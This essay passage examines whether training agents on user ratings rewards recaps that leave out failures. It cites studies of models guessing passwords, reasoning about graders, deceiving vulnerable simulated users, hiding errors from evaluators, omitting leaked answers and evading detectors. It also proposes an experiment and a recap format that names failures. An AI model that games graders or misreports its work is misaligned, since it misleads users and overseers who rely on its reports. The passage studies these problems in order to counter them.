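Anthropic's 2026 system card reports that some training tasks unintentionally rewarded the model for guessing a password, because they showed a login screen without supplying one. When Anthropic tested its models on other tasks with a login screen, they all tried to guess the credentials every time. Anthropic also found that, at the start of this training, Mythos 5.1 referred to a possible grader in most of the longer coding episodes, even though the instructions had not mentioned one. Training can therefore favour selective recaps without any reasoning about ratings, but some models do reason about how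 their work will be scored.

Users' memory also doesn't affect the rating if another AI model gives it. Advani tested five AI judges on detecting false claims of success in tau2-bench, and none scored above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The judges relied partly on whether the agent ended with confident language. Training on their scores could reward a flattering recap as soon as the agent wrote it.

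### Experiments on training with human feedback

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes part of this incentive. In its simple examples, an agent works in a computer terminal and a human evaluator sees only a log of the output. Training on the evaluator's preferences can favour hiding errors, because an evaluator who doesn't see them overestimates how well the work went.

The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which an agent does something less useful to avoid being underrated. For instance, it may show a detailed log to prove that a software installation worked, although the evaluator would rather not see it. An agent trained on ratings might similarly fill its recaps with evidence of small successes. In both cases, the evaluator lacks information rather than having forgotten it.

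In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

This result matters for the formula because the chance of noticing an omission varies from user to user. If one user in ten never checks recaps, a successes-only recap could earn less reward than a complete one on average but more from those users. An agent that could identify them might send them selective recaps and give everyone else complete ones, and tests on typical users could then miss the problem.

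*RLHS* (2025) tests a possible remedy. In ordinary training on human feedback, evaluators often judge a response before the outcome is known. *RLHS* shows evaluators a simulated outcome first. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on this later feedback produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied.

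In the ten-task case, this suggests asking the user for a rating after the customer has complained about the double bill. But *RLHS* shows the evaluator the outcome, whereas a user who rates an agent at the end of the month may have to remember it. If a selective recap makes the failure harder to recall, a later rating could lose some of the benefit of hindsight. Showing the outcome again beside the rating form would be closer to what *RLHS* did.

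Neither these training studies nor the 2026 studies that compared reports with records measured what users forgot. Xu and colleagues used language models as readers, and the users studied by Yang and colleagues had already caught the false claims. The incentive to hide bad results therefore has some experimental support, but whether it depends partly on users' forgetting remains a hypothesis.

### Why selective recaps might lose

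Recaps have to be short, so some omissions are innocent. An agent that lists the results its user asked for may leave out a failed first attempt because the second one worked. But brevity explains only part of what reports omit. Xu and colleagues gave a model the full record and had it rewrite reports at about the same length, and readers' scores rose by about 8 points. In the ten-task case, the agent could name all four failures in four short lines.

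Users may also punish omissions. Yang and colleagues classified 40% of users' messages in disputes over false or unsupported claims as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. The figure was still 31% after excluding each user's first objection. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with the problem.

These figures don't measure how much users mind an omission. The users had caught false or overstated claims, and broken software is frustrating whatever the agent reports. The comparison sessions also differed from the disputed ones in other ways. Because the disputes began when users objected, the study cannot show how many other users noticed nothing.

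A user may well notice when a recap leaves out a failure they already know about. Someone who spent an hour apologising for a double bill is likely to wonder why the recap doesn't mention it. They may also have lowered their opinion of the agent at the time, so the agent would gain less from the omission. A recap can also backfire if it arrives long after the work, because a reminder of the successes may then bring the failures back to mind.

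Being caught in an omission may lower more than one of the agent's ratings, because a user who loses trust in the agent might check later recaps more carefully and catch more omissions. But listeners who distrust a speaker can also forget more of what the speaker leaves out, so closer checking might also make the user forget more of what the recaps omit.

Finally, the advantage may be too small to detect among the other things that affect ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and a selective recap adds 2, an experimenter would need about 1,600 ratings for each kind of recap to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular product could collect that many quickly, but in a small product, chance might affect the results more than the recap does.

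### An experiment on recaps, memory and ratings

No experiment described so far tests how an agent's recap affects a user's recall and, through it, the user's rating. Such an experiment could have users watch an agent work on two projects, such as moving a firm's records and organising a conference. Each project would have ten tasks, with six successes and four failures. Users would open a message about each result and deal with its consequences, so the researchers would know that users had seen every failure.

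The agent would then send a successes-only recap of one project, a complete recap of it, or no recap. The other project would provide the baseline. Researchers would vary which project the recap covered and which tasks failed, so that one memorable task could not produce the result by itself.

The recap could arrive after five minutes or two days, and the rating could follow five minutes or a week later. Combined with the three recap conditions, these timings make 12 groups, and each user would be in only one. Users without a recap would give their ratings after the same total time as those with one.

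Users would rate the agent's work on each project before any memory test, since a test could remind them of failures. They would then write down every success and failure they could recall. Finally, they would see a list of real failures mixed with plausible ones that had not happened, and mark those they recognised. Comparing the two tests would show whether users had more trouble only with recalling failures or with recognising them as well.

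| Result of a successes-only recap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Users recall fewer failures than from the other project, and fewer than users without a recap | The recap made them forget |
| Users recall more successes but no fewer failures, and the rating rises | The recap strengthened memory for the successes |
| Users recall fewer failures, but the rating stays the same | They had formed their opinion during the work |
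| The rating rises with no change in recall or recognition | They took the recap as new evidence or responded to its tone |
| Users recall more failures after the two-day lag | The recap brought back the original work |
| The rating is lower than with no recap, though recall is similar | They noticed the omission and punished it |

Several of these effects could occur together, so a higher rating alone would not show that users had forgotten anything. Comparison with the group that received no recap would also show whether the recap had changed memory for the other project.

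The groups would need to be fairly large, because each user has only four failures to remember from each project. If users recall about half of them, independently of one another, a group of 150 would have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point loss in recall between projects. Detecting a 5-point loss with the same probability would take about 390 users per group, or nearly 4,700 across all 12. If ratings varied as much as in the earlier example, groups of that size could also detect a 5-point difference between two kinds of recap.

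The researchers could test whether training would favour the selective recap by comparing its average rating with the complete recap's. This difference already includes any drop in ratings when users notice an omission. A second version of the experiment could hide two failures from users during the work and reveal them only in the complete recap. This version would measure the incentive to hide failures separately from the incentive to leave known ones out of a reminder.

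### Writing recaps that include the failures

A recap can avoid much of the problem by naming each failure beside the task it belongs to. For part of the ten-task case, it might look like this:

| Task | Result | Evidence | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the March invoices | One customer received two | Compared the sent messages with the customer list | Cancel the second invoice |
| Move the contracts | One folder is missing | Compared the folders in the two systems | Restore it from the backup |
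| Rebuild the index | Finished | Opened every link | Nothing |

Xu and colleagues had two people examine a sample of the information that readers could not recover from reports. Both judged that most of it (55% and 59%, after weighting) concerned things the reports had mentioned in too little detail. Adding another brief mention did not help readers, but adding evidence from the record raised their scores by 19 points compared with the mention alone. That gain probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose the evidence.

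Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent report what it checked, under what conditions, and what it has not yet checked. If it has tested a program only with a simulated connection, it should say so and not promise that the program will work. For an office task, it could write that it sent the tax return but has not received confirmation.

A recap should also give successes and failures similar space, because listing only failures could bias recall the other way. In the ten-task calculation, strengthening only the failures would lower successes from 60% to 52% of the outcomes a user recalls. If space is short, the agent can describe every task in fewer words and link to the evidence.

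How the company asks for the recap may also matter. Anthropic tested models that had come across leaked answers while solving problems. The models nearly always disclosed this when asked afterwards, but were less likely to mention it in their reports if the instructions called using such answers "cheating". Even when prompted to disclose leaks, Mythos 5 did not do so in about a quarter of episodes. A plain question such as "Which tasks failed or remain unchecked?" may therefore work better than an accusation, but the company would still need to check the answer.

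Penalising only false statements could make omissions worse, because an agent can avoid being wrong about the invoices by not mentioning them. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring system with three reports on the same work, one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that is too cautious. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate report should get the highest score for reporting. A company could add a fourth report that leaves out a known failure, to check that it also scores badly.

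Automatic checks can help before the recap reaches the user. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the agent's records. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, while the same underlying model found 60% when given only a simple instruction to look for them. They warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector could teach the agent to evade it. The detector also starts from the claims in a report, so it could miss failures that the report leaves out. To catch those, a company could give another model only the recap, ask it which tasks failed, and compare its answers with a separate list of results.

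That list should not come from the agent's own account, and an automatic log may not be enough. A log would show that two invoices went out successfully, but not that they went to the same customer for the same work. The company would need to compare the invoices with its customer records to find the double bill and put it in the recap.
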